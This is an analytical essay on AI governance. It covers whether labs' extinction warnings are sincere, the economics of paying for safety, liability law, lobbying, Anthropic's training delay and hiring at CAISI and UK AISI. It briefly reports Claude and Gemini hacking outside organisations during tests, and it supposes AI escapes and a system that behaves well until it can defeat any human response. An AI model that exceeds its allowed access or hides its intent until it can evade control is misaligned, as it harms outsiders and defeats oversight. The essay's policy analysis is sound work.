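Many people doubt that the companies mean what they say. Some British parliamentarians told García Martínez that executives were exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investors. Others suspect the labs of wanting rules that hurt their competitors. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that a company with billions of dollars can easily pay for independent testing that a smaller one cannot afford. *Precisamos de um novo Tratado de Nerchinsk para a governança da IA?*, an opinion piece in the Brazilian outlet Brasil 247, calls the American safety debate a rhetorical strategy by leading companies to dominate AI governance.

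The investment theory cannot explain everyone who has issued warnings. According to García Martínez, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and some former lab employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. Current employees of AI companies have also endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, which would outlaw their employers' most ambitious work. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

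Anthropic's own reporting is harder to interpret. METR found that the company's August risk report understated how fast its research was accelerating, which would be surprising if Anthropic were trying to advertise its power. But a company could gain from sounding alarmed in essays and reassuring in documents that regulators read.

Whether the theory about competitors holds depends on the rules. The strictest duties in the FRONTIER Act would apply only to the largest developers, so they would not burden small rivals. The labs would gain more from the bill's limits on state audit rules. A lab could sincerely fear extinction and still lobby for those limits.

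Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic, says AI developers do believe their technology could cause human extinction. According to Common Dreams, he says they keep building it partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible companies would otherwise get there first. If he is right, the warnings are sincere, but the companies' judgment about what to do next is still compromised. The developers could also be wrong about the odds. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, but that is a personal estimate.

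A government with its own experts does not have to rely on anyone's sincerity. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis before his November warning, but he also had UK AISI's assessment that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) noted that the institute was not certain of this.

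## Incentives of governments and companies to prevent catastrophe

Officials can understand a danger and still have little reason to pay to reduce it. In his forum debate about nationalizing AI, Carey conceded that governments have better incentives than companies to limit harm to their own populations. Economists would explain this with externalities. A company that causes a disaster bears only a small part of the damage, while a government answers to many of the other victims. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes several things about how governments behave, and the evidence contradicts some of them.

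### What a small reduction in risk is worth

A self-interested decision-maker will pay for a safety measure up to this amount:

*fall in the probability of disaster × size of the loss × share of the loss that the decision-maker bears*

Suppose a disaster would cost the world $100 trillion, a little less than a year of global economic output, and a safety measure would cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points.

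| Decision-maker | Share of the loss | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world | 100% | $100 billion |
| A country that bears a quarter of the loss | 25% | $25 billion |
| That country's leader, who counts a tenth of the national loss | 2.5% | $2.5 billion |
| A company worth $1 trillion | at most 1% | $1 billion |

The company's share is so low because its shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. A trillion-dollar lab is realistic, since Anthropic's market value had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its shareholders would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a measure worth $100 billion to the world.

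The leader might count only a tenth of the national loss because the disaster would probably happen after the next election. The leader would then pay 2.5 times as much as the company to prevent it, instead of 25 times as much. A leader who counted less than 4% of the loss would have a weaker incentive than the company.

AI companies decide how securely to test their models, and some of these tests have already harmed outsiders, though on a smaller scale than a catastrophe would. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test of its cyber abilities, and Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

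### The judgment-proof problem

Courts could in principle give companies enough incentive to prevent catastrophe by making them pay for all the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why this fails when the harm is larger than the company's assets. In one example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility would lose only its $100 million, so it might build a plant that it should not build and then spend too little on making it safe.

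In the model, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, *L* is the loss and *y* is the injurer's assets. Society does best when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible. This happens when the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected damage. A strictly liable injurer has to pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. If it cares only about its average financial result, it will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead. When its assets are 1% of the possible loss, it stops spending on care while the last dollar still prevents $100 of expected damage. Below some level of assets, it takes no care.

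A negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it was careless, gives stronger incentives than strict liability. Suppose a safety measure reduces the chance of the $100 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.9%. A strictly liable company worth $1 trillion saves $1 billion in expected liability by adopting the measure, because it still has to pay if the disaster happens anyway. Under a negligence rule it saves $10 billion, because it owes nothing once it has taken proper care. This is still less than the measure's expected value to the world, which is $100 billion.

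Shavell assumes that courts know how much care is proper. With advanced AI they may not, since experts disagree about how to control such systems. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, law professor Gabriel Weil's summary of his own work, treats the need to prove negligence as one of two main weaknesses of American liability law in this area.

Compulsory insurance is a common remedy. Someone with only $30,000 would have little reason to buy $100,000 of cover voluntarily, because 70% of the premium would pay for losses that he could otherwise leave to his victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to frontier AI and argues that governments have to require insurance. Premiums then turn a possible future loss into a regular cost, which is higher for careless companies.

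The same paper finds strong evidence for the judgment-proof problem in studies of environmental harm. In one study it cites, Judson Boomhower examined oil and gas producers in Texas after the state made them post bonds to cover environmental damage. About 6% left the market immediately, mostly small firms that were more likely to have poor environmental records, and pollution problems became less common.

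Using insurance to make companies careful would be harder with AI. Shavell points out that insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer cannot tell how well it behaves, and METR needed months of privileged access to learn what was happening inside Anthropic. No insurer or government could pay damages of $100 trillion either. Shavell (2005) also analyses rules that bar people from a dangerous activity unless they own enough to pay for the harm they might cause. No company owns $100 trillion, so applying that rule strictly would effectively ban frontier AI.

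In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making companies pay before a catastrophe happens, because he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Courts could award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to such a disaster. If one AI escape in 10,000 would cause a $100 trillion loss, the developer would have to pay about $10 billion for each harmless or mildly harmful escape. Courts might be able to treat the hacking incidents of 2026 this way, but they would first have to estimate how close the incidents came to catastrophe.

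Weil admits in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, that this would not work for dangers that give no warning. A system that behaved well until it could defeat any human response would give no one grounds for a smaller lawsuit beforehand. He also thinks it would not be feasible to hold the first lab in a race responsible for harm that its rivals do later.

### When the executives would die too

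The injurers in Shavell's model survive the accident and lose their money. In an extinction, executives and shareholders would lose everything, including their own lives and their children's, so it is misleading to say that they bear only 1% of the harm.

This gives the executives a strong reason to avoid extinction, but they may still weigh the risk differently from other people, partly because they stand to gain far more than most from building advanced AI. Even an ordinary person might accept some danger in exchange for great benefits. In earlier work that he summarises in a 2025 paper, the economist Charles Jones found that fairly large risks of extinction could be worth taking if AI also greatly reduced deaths from other causes. People who value their remaining years differently would accept a different level of risk, but labs can build advanced AI without consulting them.

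Beliefs about probability also matter more than the table suggests, because the formula uses the decision-maker's own estimate of how much a measure would reduce the risk. A company that bears 1% of the harm and believes a safety measure would cut the risk by 10 percentage points would pay up to $100 billion for it. If its government bears 25% of the harm but believes the measure would cut the risk by only 0.1 points, the government would pay up to $25 billion. A president who considers AI takeover a hoax, as Trump said he did in September 2026, would pay nothing to prevent it, however much of the loss his country would bear.

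The labs least worried about a dangerous system have the most reason to release it. Suppose five labs could each release such a system, and their private estimates of the extinction risk are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. If each lab goes ahead whenever its estimate is below 1%, one will release the system even though the average estimate is above 7%. Shulman and Thornley describe this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* as a form of the winner's curse, the tendency of winning bidders at auctions to have overestimated the value of the prize. If a regulator could stop all five labs, the outcome would not depend on the most optimistic estimate, but the regulator could also be wrong, and its error would affect every lab.

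As Marks says, even a worried lab may keep building AI because it fears less responsible rivals. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. Until then, his decision depends on uncertain beliefs about how dangerous his own models are and what would happen without them.

### How much a government should spend

Shulman and Thornley ask what the US government should pay if it counts only American lives and uses its normal methods. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They then list measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation is as follows:

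1. Five billion deaths in a world of fewer than nine billion people would give each American at least a five in nine chance of dying. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. With 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
3. The Transportation Department uses a range of values for saving one life, of which the lowest is about $7 million. At that value the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion.
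4. If the government pays everything at the start but gets the benefit only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefit is well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the measures would still be worth $517 billion if future generations were not counted. With the paper's best guess of a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than five times the costs.

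The weakest part is the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours. Nobody can check that claim, modest as it sounds. Their result is also less about AI than it might seem, because they allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. Even so, $1 billion a year is about 100 times what Congress gives CAISI.

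In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reaches a much larger number for AI alone. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those infected. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a typical person, more than the country's annual output per person.

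How much of this to spend depends on whether spending works. In Jones's model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:

- how much the risk falls when spending rises, as a ratio of percentages (he suggests at least 0.01)
- the risk of extinction (1%)
- the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption (180)

Multiplying them gives 1.8%, so on these cautious assumptions the country should spend nearly 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

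In the main version of Jones's model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of national income every year for a decade. This version assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of the risk, and that spending an entire year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about 65% of runs. In a third of runs it was zero, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. It is also zero if the risk of extinction is 0.1% and the other main assumptions are unchanged.

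One per cent of American output is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026). A government could hardly spend that much on safety research soon, since there were only about 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 tally of the field. But people could also accept slower growth in exchange for safety, as they did during the pandemic. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei describes accepting 9% economic growth instead of 10% to "buy insurance against all of these risks". After ten years, the economy would be almost 9% smaller than if it had grown at 10%, but still more than twice its original size.

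Jones thinks the labs' externalities are huge and that doing nothing about them is almost certainly inefficient. He suggests governments might tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. If he or Shulman and Thornley are even roughly right, a government that cared only about its living citizens would already be spending far more on safety than any government does.

### Whether voters reward prevention

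Politicians might spend too little on preparing for disasters because voters do not reward them for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for preparedness spending before one. They compared federal spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in 3,141 counties, using changes within each county so that permanent differences between counties could not explain the result. Preparedness spending included flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake planning. They estimated that each dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

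The researchers suggest several reasons for the lack of reward. Relief is often paid to particular people, whereas a flood barrier protects everyone. Journalists cover rescues more than drainage works. A project's benefits may also appear only after the president who funded it has left office, and even then nobody can see the damage it prevented. This last problem is much worse for AI, because a president whose rules prevented human extinction could probably never prove it.

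Voters say they support disaster prevention more than their votes suggest. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and ran another survey in 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). When asked to choose, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Most people wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes, and many brought up prevention before the researchers mentioned it. Local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as others.

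The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it, because Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted rather than what they wanted. Politicians may also misread the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically believe that voters care more about disaster relief than about preparation. If this is the main problem, a politician who advertised a safety policy could earn votes from it.

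AI is a harder case than floods or epidemics, which most voters know about from experience or the news. Prevention may also require a larger sacrifice than the tax money a county spends on a levee, because a country that slows AI development might give up new medicines or some of its lead over China. The support that Gilens and colleagues found might not last if voters had to give up that much.

### Whether governments restrain themselves

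Governments are supposed to regulate dangerous behaviour, but they also run power stations, armies and laboratories. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private bodies that had to follow the same American pollution and drinking water laws. The public bodies broke the law more often and were less likely to face penalties.

The study covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and over 4,200 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) gives the differences:

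- Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely to break clean air rules and 20% more likely to commit high-priority violations.
- Public water utilities had 14% more health violations and were 29% more likely to break monitoring rules.

These are relative differences, and some are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking clean air rules in a typical year, so a 9% difference is about one percentage point. Public bodies may also have harder jobs. A city hospital might serve patients whom private hospitals avoid. Konisky and Teodoro controlled for local poverty and income, among other things, but cannot completely rule out this explanation. The monitoring violations are the best evidence that ownership matters, because collecting water samples on time depends more on management than on the quality of the local river.

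Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern through politics. A private utility can often raise its prices to pay for new equipment, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to provide the money. Fining a public agency takes money from the same taxpayers the regulator is trying to protect. Closing the agency may be impossible, as it would be for an environmental regulator dealing with the US Navy. Public agencies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court and administrative decisions over a dam that threatened an endangered species, then got an exemption from Congress.

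A nationalized AI project would have all these advantages over its regulator. A safety official who wanted to halt a training run might have to oppose a project the president had called vital to national security. One benefit of keeping the labs private is that it separates the people who build the models from the officials who might stop them.

The separation is weaker when the government is a major customer, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and when Anthropic still refused, he declared it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to suppliers linked to foreign adversaries.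 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and federal courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

The Pentagon made a serious argument that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, since a private company's chief executive is not accountable to voters. But the military would get most of the benefit from a Claude without limits, while other people would bear much of the risk, so in this case the externality came from the government. The limit on autonomous weapons is also more closely related to the problem of losing control of AI than most military policy is.

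Governments sometimes give up or restrict dangerous technology. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Pentagon's own policy requires human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons. But officials can usually relax a rule they made themselves when they find it inconvenient.

### Company lobbying and regulatory capture

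A government with good incentives can still serve the companies' interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that dominant firms often want regulation because it protects their share of the market. Firms can also lobby against rules that would cost them money, and they are usually better organised than the people the rules would help.

In the illustration, the safety measure is worth $100 billion to the world, or about $12 per person. If it costs a lab $5 billion, the lab could spend $100 million fighting a law that required it and would save far more than that if it won, whereas hardly anyone would write to a legislator over $12.

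Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to follow safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies publicly supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

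Anthropic took a middle position. It asked California's legislators to remove the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had occurred. After they did, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This change removed the kind of enforcement that Shavell's analysis most supports, since a lawsuit after a very large disaster comes too late to recover most of the damage. Anthropic worried that officials would punish companies for failing to follow rules that nobody yet knew how to write well. The concern was fair, but it also suited the company's financial interest.

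In 2025, lobbyists for several large technology companies supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. The House passed the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times (Big Technology, *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025). Following 50 sets of state rules would be expensive, as companies often complain, but no federal safety law was ready to replace them.

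That August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar financial reasons to avoid liability, so their different positions probably reflect different beliefs about the risk, or different strategies for winning over customers and staff.

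Companies can also lobby for restraint. In July 2026 more than 1,100 lab employees, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. Critics accused them of regulatory capture and pointed out that the industry could in theory stop the work itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). As with the FRONTIER Act, the resulting rules would determine whether the labs gain at their competitors' expense.

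### People abroad, future generations and rival states

In the illustration, a country bears a quarter of the loss. That may be about right for the United States if the loss is economic, but Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so their share of the $100 billion benefit would be $4 billion if it were divided by deaths avoided. A leader who counts a tenth of that would pay at most $400 million, which is less than the trillion-dollar company in the table would pay. Governments of smaller countries would have even less reason to act alone.

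Governments occasionally consider harm to people abroad. Shulman and Thornley point to the social cost of carbon, an official estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide emissions, in which the Biden administration included harm to other countries. Trump disbanded the group responsible for the estimate on his first day back in office in January 2025, which suggests that concern for foreigners in American policy is easy to reverse.

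Future people have no votes either. Shulman and Thornley think a democracy could not sustain a policy built on the enormous value of future generations, because such a policy might justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. They recommend spending what ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies, which would cover most of the same safety measures, plus whatever extra the public is willing to spend on the distant future. In Jones's model, adding a future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of national income. Current spending would have to rise by a much larger factor than that to reach the level that living people's interests alone would justify.

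Cooperation between countries can make expensive measures worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, if the United States paid for it alone, the cost would exceed the benefit to Americans, but a group of countries could share the cost and all benefit.

Rivalry weakens the incentive to be careful, because one country's caution may help a less careful country get ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rushed American project would carry a 2% risk of catastrophe, a slower one 1% and a Chinese project 3%. If the Americans rush, China has a 10% chance of getting there first, and the total risk is 2.1%. If slowing down raises China's chance to 40%, the total risk falls to 1.8%. Slowing down would increase the total risk only if it raised China's chance above 55%. People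 who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about slowing down. Those who think China is far behind, or just as careful, will favour it more.

Rivalry between countries is a weaker reason to avoid safety measures that take little time. Testing a model for a few weeks, or funding research on how to control it, hardly affects which country is ahead. Competition with China is therefore a much worse argument against funding CAISI properly than against pausing.

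Companies face the same problem as states. If one lab pauses, its competitors continue and may overtake it, so the lab loses its position without making the world much safer, as Fudan University explains in its account of a proposal for a collective pause. A national government can stop all the labs in its territory at once and negotiate with other governments, which no company can do. AI Futures Project previously published a plan that put international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but in *How to pace the US frontier* it says that it may be good to start with domestic rules.

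### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The company wanted at least six more weeks to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said it would wait longer if progress wasn't satisfactory. According to Scripps News, Anthropic also paused general releases of new advanced models and moved technical staff to safety work. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models.

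The formula does not easily explain this. If the delay cost Anthropic $5 billion, then at a market value of $1.3 trillion, it would have to cut the chance of losing the entire company by about 0.4 percentage points to pay for itself. Amodei may well believe it does. The delay could bring other benefits, such as better relations with regulators or an easier time recruiting researchers who worry about safety.

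Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The announcement may not have caused the rise, but a company worth over $1 trillion could evidently delay its next model without an immediate collapse in its share price. OpenAI has also held back, stopping the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns.

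Anthropic's earlier record is mixed. In February 2025 its safety team worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release by almost a week for extra tests, although competitors were preparing their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) reports that he called the decision painful. In the tests, the model proved less dangerous than the team had feared.

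Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safety protections. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth level, including its warning signs, before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that it had not defined it in that detail. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised its levels in October 2024. A company that writes its own safety rules can change them when they become inconvenient, just as a government can.

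The new delay may also have little effect on the danger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but a delay at one of them changes little for the same reason. In the same essay, he called for rules that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Such rules would also bind his competitors, so Anthropic could slow down without falling behind them.

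## How safety specialists enter and leave government

When Anthropic delayed its next model, it moved technical staff to safety work. CAISI and UK AISI have no large pool of engineers to reassign, so they have to recruit specialists from outside and keep them. Few apply on their own. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written for donors, puts the share of AI PhD graduates who enter government at less than 1%.

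### Hiring and borrowing staff

CAISI recruits through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, according to *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026). It has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, so a lab researcher could join without moving across the country. Ordinary federal hiring takes an average of about 100 days, and a security clearance can add months. Under special authorities, agencies can skip some of the usual procedure for "excepted service" posts, and NIST can appoint senior scientists above the ordinary pay grades.

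UK AISI also recruits through advertised jobs. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, an older advertisement kept by IT Jobs Watch, required a security clearance for which candidates needed at least two years of UK residency. Candidates also had to be willing to undergo a deeper check called Developed Vetting. Such a rule excludes most people now working in San Francisco, although the leader of the institute's red team is American.

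Agencies can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a university or nonprofit lend someone to the government and keep paying their salary. This helps an agency with a small budget, but the person has another employer to return to. A "special government employee" can serve for only 130 days, which need not be consecutive. David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto adviser, held his post on these terms until March 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). The 130-day limit may leave enough time to steer a policy, but hardly enough to build a team of testers.

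Governments can also train existing officials. A course that two UK AISI staff developed has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. The course gives them a basic understanding of frontier AI, so most of them are probably not safety specialists, though they might be better at recognising when they need one.

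### Fellowships

The Horizon Fellowship places experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington for up to two years. Horizon, a nonprofit, pays the fellows, and the host directs their work. The program has more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to its 2026 call for applicants, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Over 90% of the alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs when their fellowships ended.

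That is a high rate, but "policy" includes think tanks, and the figure covers people's first move, not how long they stayed. The programme also takes biologists and others who have never worked on AI, so it must have put well under 100 AI safety specialists into permanent government jobs. When Horizon had placed just over 50 people, Founders Pledge found that everyone who had finished was still in policy or public service, but thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers.

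Horizon is also slow to place people. Applicants for the 2027 group had to apply by 30 August 2026. They train part time from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and mostly start work in the summer, almost a year after applying. Several generations of models could come out before they start. Horizon now runs a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship for experienced people whom the executive branch wants as soon as possible. Its part-time career programme aims to help 100 to 150 people a year and offers grants of up to $100,000 each, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*.

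TechCongress, an older nonprofit, has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015, including 15 in January 2026, according to *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026). By the end of 2025, 35 of the 130 technologists it had placed (27%) were working as full-time congressional staff, TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reported. About two-thirds of alumni work in the public sector or for social causes more broadly, as TechCongress (2025) noted elsewhere.

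TechCongress's 27% is not directly comparable with Horizon's 90%, because TechCongress counts people who work for Congress, while Horizon counts anyone who moved into policy or government. Few TechCongress fellows are safety specialists. Past fellows include journalists, geneticists and economists, and the programme now focuses on climate and energy, government services, and science policy.

Plenty of people want to work on AI safety. Research fellowships in the field will probably produce more than 2,000 graduates in 2026. But most are junior, and many lack the citizenship, clearance or knowledge of government that a public job requires. Agencies most need senior people who can work with little supervision, and the labs want the same people.

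### Pay

The New York Times reported that UK AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000. That is about $195,000, almost exactly the 2025 maximum on the ordinary federal scale in Washington, but UK AISI used an allowance to reach it. In the older British advertisement, a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230 more than doubled the base salary of £68,770, bringing the total to £145,000. The employer also pays about 29% of base salary into a pension.

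The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI must pay its technical staff at or above the US federal pay ceiling, and pay senior researchers and team leads more. NIST's special pay authorities don't add much. The highest rate for senior scientific posts across the government was about $226,000 in 2025, roughly $30,000 above the ordinary maximum. Horizon's fellowships pay no better than government. Fellows receive $130,000 and senior fellows $190,000 or more, plus a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits.

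Labs pay far more than government. In 2025 Anthropic advertised many research jobs at over $300,000 before shares, and OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Someone who left an average OpenAI package for UK AISI's highest ordinary salary would take a pay cut of more than 85%. A few very large awards raise OpenAI's average, and a typical safety researcher may get less. Still, The New York Times found that many of the institute's staff had accepted pay cuts of this kind for what some called a "tour of duty".

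No plausible pay reform would match lab salaries. A government might still keep more people by raising pay from $195,000 to, say, $300,000, because some would accept a large pay cut but can't afford one this large for ten years in London or Washington. Low pay probably also selects applicants with strong beliefs about the danger, since a researcher who is very afraid of AI is more likely to take an 85% pay cut than one who only finds the work interesting.

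Interesting research may also keep some specialists in government. *Reflections on AISI* is a first-person account by a researcher who left Google DeepMind for the institute, expecting to give up technical safety research and advise policymakers. The institute then started its own research, including work on controlling AI systems that might misbehave. A testing agency that only ran standard evaluations would have less to offer such a researcher.

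### Conflicts of interest

A recruit from a lab may have to give up shares as well as pay. American law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their finances. A CAISI evaluator who held Anthropic shares would have to sell them, avoid working on Anthropic's models or get a waiver. CAISI has about 30 people and a handful of companies to test, so an evaluator who had to avoid one company would be much less useful.

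Ian Hogarth, the tech investor who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and about $1.3 trillion by the end of November 2026. Over that period, $10,000 of shares would have grown to about $3 million, before dilution from later share issues. Hogarth told The New York Times that he had a mortgage and that selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all".

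The rule is sensible, since an official with $3 million in a lab's shares has an obvious reason not to delay its next model. It costs the earliest employees of the leading labs the most, and some of them joined because they were worried about safety.

### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He would have been its first director with a background in AI safety research. He is not the director now, and there are two accounts of why.

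The Washington Post reported that CAISI's new director, Burns, had been asked to resign. He had been in the job for four days, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post story, the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

The Commerce Department selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through onboarding, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). A department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article originally said Burns would leave CAISI, but an editor's note says the wording was changed.

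These accounts conflict over whether Burns had started the job, but hardly over the reason, because the department didn't give one. It could have chosen someone else because the White House objected. The Post's explanation seems more likely given the timing and the dispute with Anthropic. But Burns came straight from Anthropic, so it is odd that anyone needed to "realise" where he had worked. Perhaps Commerce never asked the White House, or somebody there changed their mind.

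The administration has not barred everyone with ties to Anthropic. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to be a trustee of the body that elects part of Anthropic's board, and he kept his job. He joined under President Biden and has a less visible post than the director. Still, a lab researcher considering a senior federal job now has to consider that they could lose it within a week. By then they may already have sold shares or given up unvested ones, and they will not get them back.

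Fall lasted slightly longer. He resigned in July after about three months, and neither he nor the department gave a public reason, according to Mitchell's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026). Weeks earlier, Commerce had imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their hacking abilities, then lifted them after about two weeks. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and found them extremely strong. No public evidence connects these events to Fall's departure. Arvind Raman was already running NIST when he became acting director, so he could give CAISI only part of his time.

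### Other departures and moves to the labs

Other federal AI officials left too. Lynne Parker and Dean Ball left the White House science office in 2025 after the administration published its AI Action Plan, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*. Parker had joined that January. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Sriram Krishnan, who worked with Sacks, planned to leave by the end of June 2026. People who come to write one document often leave once it is done, so these departures are less worrying than losing evaluators in the middle of their work.

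UK AISI has also changed leaders. In September 2026, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) addressed a letter to Henry de Zoete as the institute's director, so by then he had replaced Adam Beaumont, the interim head. De Zoete had advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak's government set up the institute.

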